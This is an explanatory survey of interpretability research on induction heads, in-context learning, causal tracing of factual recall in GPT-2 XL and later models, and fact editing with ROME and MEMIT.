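In the corrected diagram, key composition with the previous-token head is as important as before, but there is more composition elsewhere, mostly because two of the induction heads also rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. The original description was too simple because it attributed all significant composition to one first-layer head. The correction is consistent with the Redwood result that matching on more than one preceding token improved the approximation.

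### Removing paths by replacing activations

The composition scores suggested that virtual heads hardly mattered in this model. But 144 weak paths might still matter together, so Elhage and colleagues measured their joint effect. Ordinary ablation cannot do this, since a path through two heads has no activation of its own. They used repeated runs on the same text:

1. Run the model and save every head's attention pattern.
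2. Run it again with those patterns forced. Save each head's output, but add zeros to the residual stream in its place. The loss now reflects only the direct path.
3. Run it again with the same patterns. Save each head's new output, but add the output saved in step 2. Those saved outputs came from heads that read only the embeddings, so the loss now reflects the direct path and all paths through one head.
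4. Repeat, adding the outputs saved in step 3. This includes paths through two heads, which in a two-layer model completes the full computation.

The difference in loss between successive runs gives the contribution of paths of each length. Paths through two heads reduced the loss only slightly. Among single heads, those in the second layer reduced it most.

The procedure is an early use of activation replacement on a language model. Unlike activation patching, it takes the replacement values from an earlier run on the same text, so it separates short paths from long ones but does not isolate any piece of information in the prompt. The attention patterns stay fixed, so the test covers only value composition and would miss the induction circuit's key composition, which works entirely by changing an attention pattern.

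### Why the weights are hard to read in larger models

Elhage and colleagues name the lack of MLP layers as the main weakness of their analysis. Since MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters and many attention heads interact with them, the method can explain less than a third of the parameters. The nonlinear function in each MLP layer also prevents the expansion into paths. The researchers could still write down what feeds a neuron and what it affects, but they had little success working out what individual neurons represent.

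Even without MLP layers, the circuits are hard to understand because they are so large. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one expanded OV circuit has about 2.5 billion entries. The researchers say they understand a one-layer model the way one understands a huge linear regression, where every number has a clear meaning but nobody can keep them all in mind. Individual entries can also mislead. A head may give a skip-trigram no weight only because another head already handles it, and QK entries for different current tokens are not on a common scale.

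The details of the mechanism may also differ between models. The models in this study add position information only to queries and keys, whereas GPT-2 adds it to the residual stream. Olsson and colleagues report evidence of a second kind of induction head in GPT-2. In this version, an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and copies its position vector, and the induction head uses query composition to attend to the position after that copy.

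### Larger models in 2022

Olsson and colleagues asked whether induction heads produce most in-context learning, a model's use of earlier text to improve its predictions without changing its weights. They could not read the weights of models with MLP layers, so they defined induction heads by behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raise that token's logit.

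"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022) measured in-context learning as the fall in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. It applied this measure to 34 models, including small ones with one to six layers and a series of standard transformers with 13 million to 13 billion parameters.

In models with more than one layer, in-context learning improved abruptly early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The fall in loss grew from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4. (A nat is the unit of loss measured with natural logarithms, and a fall of 0.4 nats makes the right token about 1.5 times as probable.) Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models showed neither change.

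This timing is correlational evidence, and the researchers discuss other explanations. A model might learn how to combine heads in general during that window, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms together. The researchers also had only about 15 snapshots of training for the large models, which makes a coincidence less surprising.

The researchers got stronger evidence by changing the architecture to let each head mix every token's key with the key of the token before it, so that an induction head no longer needed a previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models showed the abrupt improvement, and two-layer models showed it earlier than usual. The experiment shows that induction heads are enough to produce the improvement in small models, but larger models could have additional mechanisms.

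The most direct evidence came from more than 50,000 ablations of single heads, all in the small models. In models without MLP layers, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. In models with MLP layers, the results looked similar but were harder to interpret, because removing a head can also disturb neurons that depend on its usual output. The ablations kept all later attention patterns fixed, so they did not measure how much the previous-token head helps the induction head find its target.

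Olsson and colleagues graded their overall evidence as follows.

| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

For the largest model they also gave examples of heads that fit the definition and do more than literal copying. One attended to the matching word when the text repeated a sentence in another language. Another worked on lines such as "March fish: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type. These selected examples show what such heads can do, but not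 how much of a large model's in-context learning depends on them.

### Findings of 2025 and 2026

Researchers also use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, in which the prompt gives several examples of a task and then a new case. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs carry a compact representation of the task, and found that few-shot learning depends mainly on the function-vector heads.

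Function-vector heads were identified by a form of activation patching. The corrupted prompts contained examples with shuffled answers, and the patch replaced a head's output with its average over uncorrupted prompts for the same task. Heads scored highest when patching them did most to restore the correct answer.

The study covered 12 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven of them, the top 2% of induction heads and the top 2% of function-vector heads did not overlap. But heads that scored high on one measure tended to score fairly high on the other, so ablating "induction heads" could remove function-vector heads as well. When the top function-vector heads were left intact, ablating induction heads in models above 1 billion parameters hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as ablating random heads. On the measure Olsson and colleagues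 used, the fall in loss between the 50th and 500th token, induction heads mattered more in models above 345 million parameters. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from using the term "in-context learning" for two different measurements.

Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found the same division in three newly trained models of the 3-billion-parameter class. Ablating induction heads did more damage at later token positions, while the damage from ablating function-vector heads mostly levelled off. Induction heads eventually became more important than function-vector heads for predicting late tokens in the two models that gained depth by reusing layers, but not in the ordinary model. One of the two duplicated layers during training, and the other ran the same block twice.

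In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt also saw many function-vector heads start out as induction heads, and never the reverse. They suggested that models may learn induction as a step toward the more complex mechanism. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested whether training needs this step. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model but excluded from the loss every token that an induction head could predict (31.7% of the data). By the end of training, its accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66% lower than a normally trained model's. A control model, trained with the same number of randomly chosen tokens excluded, copied about as well as the normal model after 5,000 steps (93.5% against 93.7%), while the test model scored 13.3%.

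The researchers then gave the model 34 few-shot tasks whose answers it had to produce itself, such as naming a country's capital. It scored 19.5%, close to the normal model's 20.6%. When no example in the prompt shared the right answer, it outscored the normal model, 22.1% to 15.1%. These abilities developed at about the same time as in the normal model, but without the abrupt change. The model still had some induction heads, though fewer and weaker ones, so these abilities may need a little induction, but they don't require strong induction heads to form suddenly.

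Later studies support the role of induction heads in copying. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that ablating all induction heads reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on synthetic token sequences. A 3-billion-parameter model stayed above chance but got much worse, and ablating equally many other heads had little effect. In *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), 1.7-billion-parameter models with a built-in copying component copied better than ordinary models and developed only 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15.

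Newer work also supports the idea that induction extends to more abstract patterns. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "symbolic induction heads" that continue a pattern of abstract variables instead of particular tokens. Their outputs resemble function vectors, so induction heads and function-vector heads may be less separate than the ablations suggest.

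Copying can also compete with the right answer. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models prompts that define endings for made-up words, such as "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. After the example "big one zud = zud-or-um", the right form for "big many wug" is "wug-or-nak", while copying the nearest example gives "wug-or-um". Six models clearly preferred the copied form and eight the right one. In a 360-million-parameter model, the researchers penalised ten heads that favoured the copied form until those heads almost stopped attending to the misleading ending, but the model still never produced the right form.

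## Factual recall in GPT-2 XL (2022): causal tracing

When GPT-2 completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", it can't copy the answer from the prompt as an induction head would, so the answer must come from the model's weights. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues tried to find where in the model this recall happens. GPT-2 has MLP layers, so they could not expand it into readable paths as Elhage and colleagues had done with smaller models. Instead, they adapted the indirect effects of Vig and colleagues and called the method causal tracing. Most of their results are for GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, numbered here from 0.

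### The three runs

Meng and colleagues treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Space Needle", "is in downtown" and "Seattle". The prompt contains the first two, and the experiment measures the probability the model assigns to the third.

1. **Clean run.** Run the model on the prompt and save all activations.
2. **Corrupted run.** Add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, then let the model run as usual. Each entry of the noise comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 3σ, where σ is the standard deviation of token embeddings in a sample of text. The other words keep their embeddings, so the model can still tell that the sentence needs a city but has lost much of the information about which landmark it describes.
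3. **Restored run.** Run the noisy prompt again, but overwrite one state with its value from the clean run. A state is the residual stream at one token position after one layer.

The researchers repeated this with ten samples of noise for each prompt. If P is the probability of the right answer, the two effects are:

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

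Causal tracing is a form of denoising that uses probability as its metric. Its effects are differences in probability, measured in percentage points, whereas Vig and colleagues had used ratios. Recovery is the indirect effect as a share of the total effect. In GPT-2 XL, a ten-token prompt has 480 states, and each requires a separate restored run for every noise sample.

### Results on 1,000 facts

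Meng and colleagues had GPT-2 XL continue prompts built from fact templates. They kept the texts in which it named the right object before any other capitalised word, and randomly sampled 1,000 of them. The results therefore apply to facts the model gets right.

The right answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted run, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring states had a large effect at two sites. The researchers expected the late site, at the last token of the prompt in the upper layers, because the model makes its prediction from that position. The early site, at the last token of the subject, was a new finding. Despite its name, it lies mostly in the middle layers.

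| Restored activations | Position | Layers | Indirect effect (points) | Share of total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state | Last token of the subject | 15 | 8.7 | 47% |
| MLP outputs | Last token of the subject | Ten, around layer 17 | 6.6 | 35% |
| Attention outputs | Last token of the subject | Ten | 1.6 | 9% |
| Attention outputs | Last token of the prompt | Ten, around layer 32 | 8.0 | 43% |

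In a decoder-only model, the last token of the subject is the first position where the whole name is available. After "Space" alone, the text could still continue with "Shuttle".

Like other recovery scores, the shares need not add up to 100%, and the MLP row and the last attention row may count the same information twice.

The table shows averages for a fixed layer and position, which understate the effect in individual texts because the best layer varies. When the researchers picked the best state at the subject's last token for each text, the average probability rose to 19.5%, or 59% of the total effect. With the best window of MLP outputs anywhere in the prompt, it rose to 23.6%, or 81%. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because picking the maximum of many scores also selects for chance variation.

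### Why the windows cover ten layers

Restoring the output of a single MLP or attention layer had almost no effect. A hidden state contains the sum of everything added so far, so restoring the state after layer 15 replaces the noisy embedding and the outputs of 16 attention layers and 16 MLP layers at that position. Restoring one MLP output replaces only one of those 33 terms.

Meng and colleagues concluded that the decisive information accumulates over many layers, so they restored the outputs of ten consecutive layers together, from four layers below the one being tested to five above it. Their reported score for layer 17, for example, comes from restoring layers 13 to 22.

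Restoring ten layers at once greatly reduces resolution, since ten layers are about a fifth of the model. Neighbouring windows share nine of their ten layers, so the scores form a smooth curve even if the importance of single layers varies sharply. Restoring a single layer has a negligible effect, which suggests that no one layer is decisive, but the windowed results cannot show which of the ten matter. The first two rows of the table are also hard to compare, because one gives the effect of restoring a single vector and the other the effect of restoring ten.

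### Freezing the MLP layers

A clean state at the subject's last token could raise the probability of "Seattle" for two reasons. It might already contain the location, or it might contain only the identity of the landmark, which MLP layers further up then use to look up the location. To separate these cases, Meng and colleagues prevented the MLP layers from responding to the restored state:

1. In the corrupted run, save the output of every MLP layer at the subject's last token.
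2. In a restored run, put the clean state back at that token after some layer l.
3. In all MLP layers above l, replace the output at that token with the saved corrupted value.
4. Compare the indirect effect with the one from an ordinary restored run.

The difference between the two effects is the part that passes through the MLP layers. This is a version of Pearl's path-specific effects.

Restoring a state in the lowest layers had almost no effect when the MLP layers were frozen, but freezing them made little difference when the restored state was in a higher layer. A clean state in a low layer therefore helps only if later MLP layers can process it. By the upper layers, most of that processing is complete.

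The gap has to close towards the top of the model because fewer MLP layers remain to be frozen, so the informative results are the layers where it closes and the comparison with attention. When the researchers froze the attention outputs at the same token instead, they saw no similar transition. This test affects only what attention brings into the subject's last token, and later heads can still copy information from there to the end of the prompt.

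The frozen layers still add the outputs they computed for the noisy subject to the residual stream, and these outputs may conflict with the restored state. Part of the lost effect could come from this conflict.

### The localised factual association hypothesis

From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed a mechanism with three steps:

1. At the subject's last token, the middle MLP layers receive a vector that identifies the subject.
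2. Each of them adds properties of the subject that the model memorised in training, and these accumulate in the residual stream.
3. Attention heads in the upper layers copy the accumulated information to the last token of the prompt.

The hypothesis places factual associations in the middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject. This is consistent with an earlier proposal by Geva and colleagues that MLP layers act as memories, and with the copying role that Elhage and colleagues had found for attention heads.

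The researchers also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well, because Zhao and colleagues had found that reordering transformer layers changes their behaviour very little. To test the conjecture, they edited the weights of a single MLP layer with ROME, a method described in the next section.

Tracing supports some parts of the hypothesis better than others. In "The Space Needle is in downtown", the relation comes after the subject. The state at "Needle" cannot depend on later words, so the model computes it without information about whether the prompt calls for a city, an architect or a height. If the MLP layers recall anything at that point, they must recall many properties at once, and a later step must select the right one. Tracing with noise on the subject does not test that selection, because the relation words stay intact in all three runs.

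The frozen-layer test also does not show what the MLP layers compute. They could be retrieving the location or combining the pieces of the name into a representation of the landmark, from which other components later extract the location. In either case, the low layers would depend on the MLP layers above them. Later studies of recall attribute more of the extraction to attention heads.

Li, Chen and Wang (2024), in *Trace and Edit Relation Associations in GPT*, tried to trace relations instead of subjects. Their heat maps pointed to the early MLP layers and the last MLP layer. But they asked the model to name the relation between two things in a given sentence, which is different from recalling a fact.

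### Exceptions

Some facts do not follow the average pattern. For the file system "NTFS", the MLP layers at the last letter of the name were decisive for the answer "Microsoft", as the hypothesis predicts. For "Windows Media Player", in a very similar sentence, the decisive token was "Windows", and the information seemed to pass through attention at "Media".

Similarly, when the model gave Tokyo as the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters, the answer depended on "Mitsubishi" and hardly at all on "Electric". For Madame de Montesson's place of death, the most important token was "Madame". In one of these two examples, restoring the last token of the name made the right answer less likely.

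Meng and colleagues selected facts by whether the model answered correctly, which cannot separate recall from a good guess. In the "Madame" example, GPT-2 XL may have guessed a French city from the French title without knowing anything about the person. In another example, no part of the subject's name was decisive, and the model seemed to guess "piano" from the word "performing" in the prompt.

### The choice of noise

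The early site might stand out only because it is the last position with noise. To check this, Meng and colleagues also added noise to the token after the subject. The effects became somewhat smaller, since the model lost part of the relation, but they remained concentrated at the subject's last token.

They also varied the noise itself:

- **Smaller noise.** With a standard deviation of σ instead of 3σ, the total effect was so small that they could hardly distinguish the effects of individual states.
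- **Uniform noise between −3σ and 3σ.** The total effect was large enough for tracing but smaller than with the original noise. This is what one would expect, since such noise has a standard deviation of only about 1.7σ.
- **Noise with the same mean and covariance as real embeddings.** This again gave a smaller but usable effect.

All of these checks still corrupt the subject with random noise, which produces vectors that don't match any real word. Replacing the subject with another name avoids this, and later replications compared the two methods.

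The researchers also compared tracing with integrated gradients, a method that scores an activation by adding up the gradients of the output along a path from a baseline to the activation's actual value. Its heat maps were scattered and did not highlight the subject's last token or the middle MLP layers. The researchers compared the maps only by eye and on a few example prompts, so the result is weak evidence about gradient methods in general. In 2026, a different gradient score picked out the same site as tracing in two newer models.

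### Other GPT models

Meng and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion, 44 layers). They adjusted the noise to the size of each model's embeddings and left out facts for which the larger models predicted a different object. Both models had an early site at the subject's last token, where MLP layers played a large role, and attention again played a larger role than MLP layers at the end of the prompt. GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large also had the early MLP site, though the layers with the largest effects differed between models.

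The results differed from those for GPT-2 XL in two ways. Restoring states before the subject's last token made the right answer less likely in GPT-NeoX, but had little effect in GPT-2 XL. In both GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, attention in the first few layers mattered more at the subject's last token than it did in GPT-2 XL. The researchers suggested that a model with fewer layers has to gather the parts of a name within one or two layers. This could explain the result for GPT-J, but it fits GPT-NeoX less well, since that model has only four fewer layers than GPT-2 XL.

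### A model without attention or MLP layers

Mamba is a recurrent language model that carries information from token to token in a running state. It has a stack of identical blocks instead of attention and MLP layers. In each block, one branch brings in information from earlier tokens, a second branch gates the first, and an output matrix writes the result to the residual stream.

Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, traced 400 facts in a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters. They swapped the subject for another, such as Michael Jordan for Pelé, instead of adding noise. They found the same two sites. Up to layer 46, only states at the subject's last token had a strong effect, and after that layer almost all of the effect came from states at the end of the prompt. They found this division sharper than in Pythia-2.8b, a transformer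 of similar size.

The components' roles carried over less well. The branch that brings in earlier information mattered mainly at the late site, much like attention in GPT-2 XL. But no part of the block acted only at the early site, unlike the MLP layers in transformers. The gate had slightly more effect there, but it was very weak. When Sen Sharma and colleagues repeated the freezing experiment, blocking either branch or the block's output reduced the effect of early states, and blocking the output reduced it most. The output was also the most important part at the late site.

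This suggests that the order of the two steps, processing at the subject and then transfer to the end of the prompt, does not depend on the transformer architecture, although the division of work between MLP layers and attention does.

### Models that also read images

LLaVA is a language model that receives an image as 576 additional vectors. Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, found that standard causal tracing did not work on it. With noise on so many vectors, restoring a few activations could hardly recover the answer. They changed the text instead. For a photo of the Space Needle and the question "Which city is this building located in?", they replaced "this building" with "Taj Mahal" in the corrupted prompt, so that the model no longer needed the image.

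The important MLP layers were 1 to 4 in LLaVA-7B and 4 to 7 in the text-only model it builds on. Restoring a single layer was enough to produce an effect in LLaVA, although windows of three layers gave more consistent results. The text-only model needed windows of at least five. LLaVA was given a picture where the text-only model was given a name, so the difference may reflect the task as much as the model.

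Later studies of vision-language models trace how they recognise what is in a picture rather than how they recall facts. *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that attention and MLP layers contribute most around layer 14 of LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat. In *Where To Look?* (2026), Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh found that the image tokens with the largest effects often lie outside the part of the picture the question is about.

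### Newer language models

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho et al., 2025) repeated the tracing and freezing experiments on 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families, with 100 facts per model. The early site was again at the subject's last token. In most GPT and LLaMA models, early MLP layers had the largest effect there. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, restoring early attention layers also had a large effect. DeepSeek models built on LLaMA resembled LLaMA models.

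The result was different when the researchers froze the layers where the effects were most concentrated and measured how much of the indirect effect disappeared.

| Model | Attention frozen | MLP frozen |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 84% |

By this measure, MLP layers matter far more than attention in all four models, including the two in which restoring attention had worked well. Choe and colleagues argue that freezing fails to suppress attention because information can take other routes. They may be right, but then the early attention layers would be sufficient without being necessary, as in the imaginary circuit where component C needs only one of A and B.

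In a third test, they replaced the outputs of five consecutive layers with zeros at the subject's last token. They then counted how many of the model's top 50 predicted tokens were related to the subject, which is a looser measure than the probability of the right answer. Removing early attention layers greatly reduced this count in most Qwen models. Results varied within model families. LLaMA-3.2-3B depended on early attention, and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gave inconsistent results.

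In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) compared two ordinary models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with two masked diffusion models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. A masked diffusion model starts with blanks in place of the answer and fills them in over several steps. Each position can use information from the text after it as well as before it, so the subject's full name is available at positions before its last token.

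All four models still had an early site at that token, mainly in the MLP layers. In Qwen and Dream, early attention layers made a smaller contribution, which agrees only partly with the findings of Choe and colleagues. LLaDA provides stronger evidence than Dream that the site does not depend on processing text from left to right, because LLaDA's developers trained it from scratch. Dream started from Qwen's weights and could have inherited the pattern.

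The effect was much weaker in the diffusion models. For the third of facts each model was most confident about, restoring activations at the early site recovered at most 86% of the lost probability in LLaMA, 77% in Qwen, 53% in Dream and 31% in LLaDA. Park and Jo averaged the shares recovered for individual facts, so these numbers are not directly comparable with the 47% for GPT-2 XL. When they compared facts with similar clean probabilities, the gap remained, with LLaDA's peak 18 to 57% as high as LLaMA's and Dream's 41 to 72% as high as Qwen's. They conclude that recall in diffusion models is spread over more layers and positions.

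Park and Jo also checked the two diffusion models with other methods. Setting ten MLP layers at a time to zero did the most damage in the same range of layers. A simple gradient score, the activation multiplied by the gradient of the answer's log-probability, also pointed to those layers.

Many recent models replace each MLP layer with a mixture of experts, a set of smaller MLPs, and use only a few of them to process each token. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) asked whether a restored layer's effect comes from one expert. They added noise to the subject as before, but restored activations only at the last token of the prompt, so their results concern the late site. For each model, they used half of 256 facts to choose a layer and an expert, then tested the choice on the other half.

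In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128 experts per layer for each token, restoring layer 44 raised the logit difference by 0.90. A single expert accounted for 0.46 of this and had a much larger effect than the other active experts. In Mixtral-8x7B, which uses 2 of 8, restoring layer 19 raised the logit difference by 0.46, but the chosen expert contributed only 0.10 and had a smaller effect than the other active ones. The two active experts together had a larger effect than other pairs. Tracing whole layers therefore cannot show whether a layer's high score comes from one of its parts or from several in combination.

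In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) ran a newer test with the Space Needle prompt on six Pythia models. Only the largest, with 12 billion parameters, gave "Seattle" a meaningful probability, and it showed the same two groups of layers. Within each group, the restored probability fluctuated from layer to layer without a clear trend. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that many layers do similar work and that their errors partly cancel out. This would fit the conjecture that the middle layers are interchangeable, but the result comes from one prompt and one sample of noise.

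Researchers now also use causal tracing to study behaviour other than recall. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) applies it to how Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1 judge the credibility of sources. The wording that made an analyst seem credible had a strong effect when the analyst was alone in an opinion, but almost none when a majority agreed. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces a hidden trigger phrase that makes an 8-billion-parameter model switch from English to French. The MLP in that model's last layer had by far the largest effect, and the MLPs in its middle layers had no positive effect, so the importance of middle MLP layers for factual recall in GPT-2 XL does not extend to everything a transformer does.

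## Editing facts as a test of where they are stored

Causal tracing pointed to the middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject, but because it only swaps activations, it cannot show that those layers' weights store the fact. Meng and colleagues therefore tried to change the weights of one middle MLP layer so that GPT-2 XL would give a new answer, such as "Paris" for the location of the Space Needle. If the layer can store facts, a small change to it should replace one fact, carry over to other wordings and leave other facts unchanged. They called the method ROME, for Rank-One Model Editing.

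### The MLP layer as a memory

The last step of an MLP layer multiplies its neurons' activations by an output matrix W. Meng and colleagues treat W as a linear associative memory, a matrix that stores pairs of vectors. The key k of each pair is the set of neuron activations that represents a subject, and the value v is the vector the layer adds to the residual stream. (These keys and values are unrelated to those of attention heads.) If K has the stored keys as its columns and V the stored values, W is the matrix that makes WK as close as possible to V.

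An edit adds one new pair:

1. **Choose the key.** Run the model on the subject's name after each of 50 short pieces of generated text. Record the neuron activations at the last token of the name, and average them to get k*.
2. **Choose the value.** Use gradient descent to find a vector v* that makes the model predict "Paris" when it replaces the layer's output at that token. The objective also penalises changes in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the landmark keeps its other properties.
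3. **Change the matrix.** Find the matrix that returns exactly v* for k* and disturbs the stored pairs as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Here C = KKᵀ, which measures how strongly the stored keys use each direction. The stored keys of a trained model are unknown, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from neuron activations on Wikipedia text. Multiplying Ŵ by k* cancels the denominator and gives Wk* + (v* − Wk*) = v*. The update has rank one because it is a column vector times a row vector. It shifts the output for every other key along Λ, by an amount that depends on that key's dot product with C⁻¹k*.

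For example, a layer with two neurons and a two-dimensional output might store the pairs (2, 0) → (4, 0) and (0, 1) → (0, 1). Then W has rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), and C has rows (4, 0) and (0, 1). The new key (1, 1) currently returns (2, 1), and the edit should make it return (2, 6).

- C⁻¹k* = (0.25, 1), and its dot product with k* is 1.25.
- Λ = ((2, 6) − (2, 1)) / 1.25 = (0, 4).
- The update has rows (0, 0) and (1, 4), so Ŵ has rows (2, 0) and (1, 5).

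Ŵ returns (2, 6) for (1, 1), as intended. The stored keys return (4, 2) and (0, 5), a total squared error of 20. Without C in the formula, the error would be 31.25. Some error is unavoidable because the two stored pairs already determine the matrix in two dimensions. A real MLP layer has thousands of neurons, and a new key can be nearly independent of most others. Even in this small example, the key (4, −1) is orthogonal to (0.25, 1), so its output stays the same.

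### Results on CounterFact

To test such edits, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records, each with a false statement for the model to adopt. After an edit, they compare the probabilities of the new object ("Paris") and the old one ("Seattle") on three kinds of prompt:

- **Efficacy score:** the share of edited prompts on which the new object is more probable than the old one.
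- **Paraphrase score:** the same share for rewordings of the prompt.
- **Neighbourhood score:** the share of prompts about similar subjects, such as other Seattle landmarks, on which the old object is still more probable.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any one of them is low. The results below are for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 records. Constrained fine-tuning limits how far each weight can move, and MEND trains a second network to predict the weight changes.

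| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

Fine-tuning taught the model the new answer but also made it place many other landmarks in Paris. Constrained fine-tuning mostly avoided this, but the model often failed to give the new answer when the prompt was reworded. ROME did well on all three scores. When 15 volunteers compared texts from the edited models, they chose ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact 1.8 times as often as they chose text from constrained fine-tuning, though they found ROME's text somewhat less fluent.

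These scores show that changing one layer is enough to install a fact, but not that the old fact was stored in that layer. To test where facts are stored, Meng and colleagues compared edits at different layers and tokens. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject, and they generalised best around layer 18, within the early site that tracing had found. Edits at other tokens generalised poorly to new wordings or also changed the model's answers about other subjects. They took this match between tracing and editing as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts. But they averaged both the tracing effects and the editing scores over many facts, so the match does not show that tracing finds the right layer for any particular fact.

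In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) also used tracing to design MEMIT, the successor to ROME, for inserting thousands of facts at once. In GPT-J, they found that the effect of restoring states depended on the MLP layers up to about layer 8, so MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8. It first finds the change needed in the residual stream after layer 8. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of that change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on, until layer 8 supplies the rest. After 10,000 edits on zsRE, a question-answering dataset, the model gave the new answer for 96.7% of the edited questions with MEMIT and 21.0% with ROME, whose edits were made one after another. Accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 27.0% before the edits to 26.6% with MEMIT and 0.9% with ROME.

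The failure of repeated ROME edits is consistent with many facts sharing one memory, because each update slightly disturbs the other stored pairs. MEMIT has the same problem when it makes its edits one at a time. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that the neighbourhood score declines continuously for both methods as these edits accumulate.

### Comparing tracing and editing fact by fact

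Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, asked whether edits work better at layers where tracing finds a larger effect for the fact in question. They used 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For many of these, the tracing effect peaked in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT edit. (Hase and colleagues count layers from 1, so that range is 4 to 9 in their numbering.)

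For each fact, they edited nine different layers with ROME, one at a time, and measured success with a rewrite score. If P is the probability of the new, false answer:

rewrite score = (P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

The tracing effect here is the recovery from restoring a window of five MLP layers, taken at the token where that recovery is largest. At layer 6, the default for ROME in GPT-J, its correlation with the rewrite score was −0.13. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. A regression that used only the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and adding it to the choice of layer raised the total only to 94.8%.

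The 94.7% mostly reflects failed edits at the last layer, rather than a large effect of small differences in depth. The average rewrite score was above 96% at every other layer tested, so tracing had little left to predict within those layers. The paraphrase score is more informative because the choice of layer explains only 27.9% of its variance. Adding the tracing effect raised this to just 30.3%.

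The result also held for GPT-2 XL, for zsRE, for wider tracing windows and for tracing effects measured only at the subject's last token. Zeroing MLP outputs instead of restoring them gave no better predictions of edit success. Hase and colleagues found that tracing was no more useful for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, even though an edit at the wrong layer should be most likely to fail for these facts.

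### Making the edit more like the trace

Replacing a fact is a different task from recovering it in a noisy run, so Hase and colleagues designed four more editing problems, some of them closer to tracing. They tried ROME, MEMIT and constrained fine-tuning of one or five layers. The table uses the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in". Error Injection is the original problem. The last column gives the largest increase in explained variance, in percentage points, from adding the tracing effect as a predictor alongside the choice of layer.

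| Problem | Subject | Goal of the edit | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | Intact | Make "Sweden" more probable | 0.2 |
| Tracing Reversal | Intact | Produce the answer the model gives when the subject is noisy | 1.5 |
| Fact Erasure | Intact | Make "Spain" less probable | 0.3 |
| Fact Amplification | Intact | Make "Spain" more probable | 1.1 |
| Fact Forcing | Noisy | Make "Spain" more probable | 3.2 |

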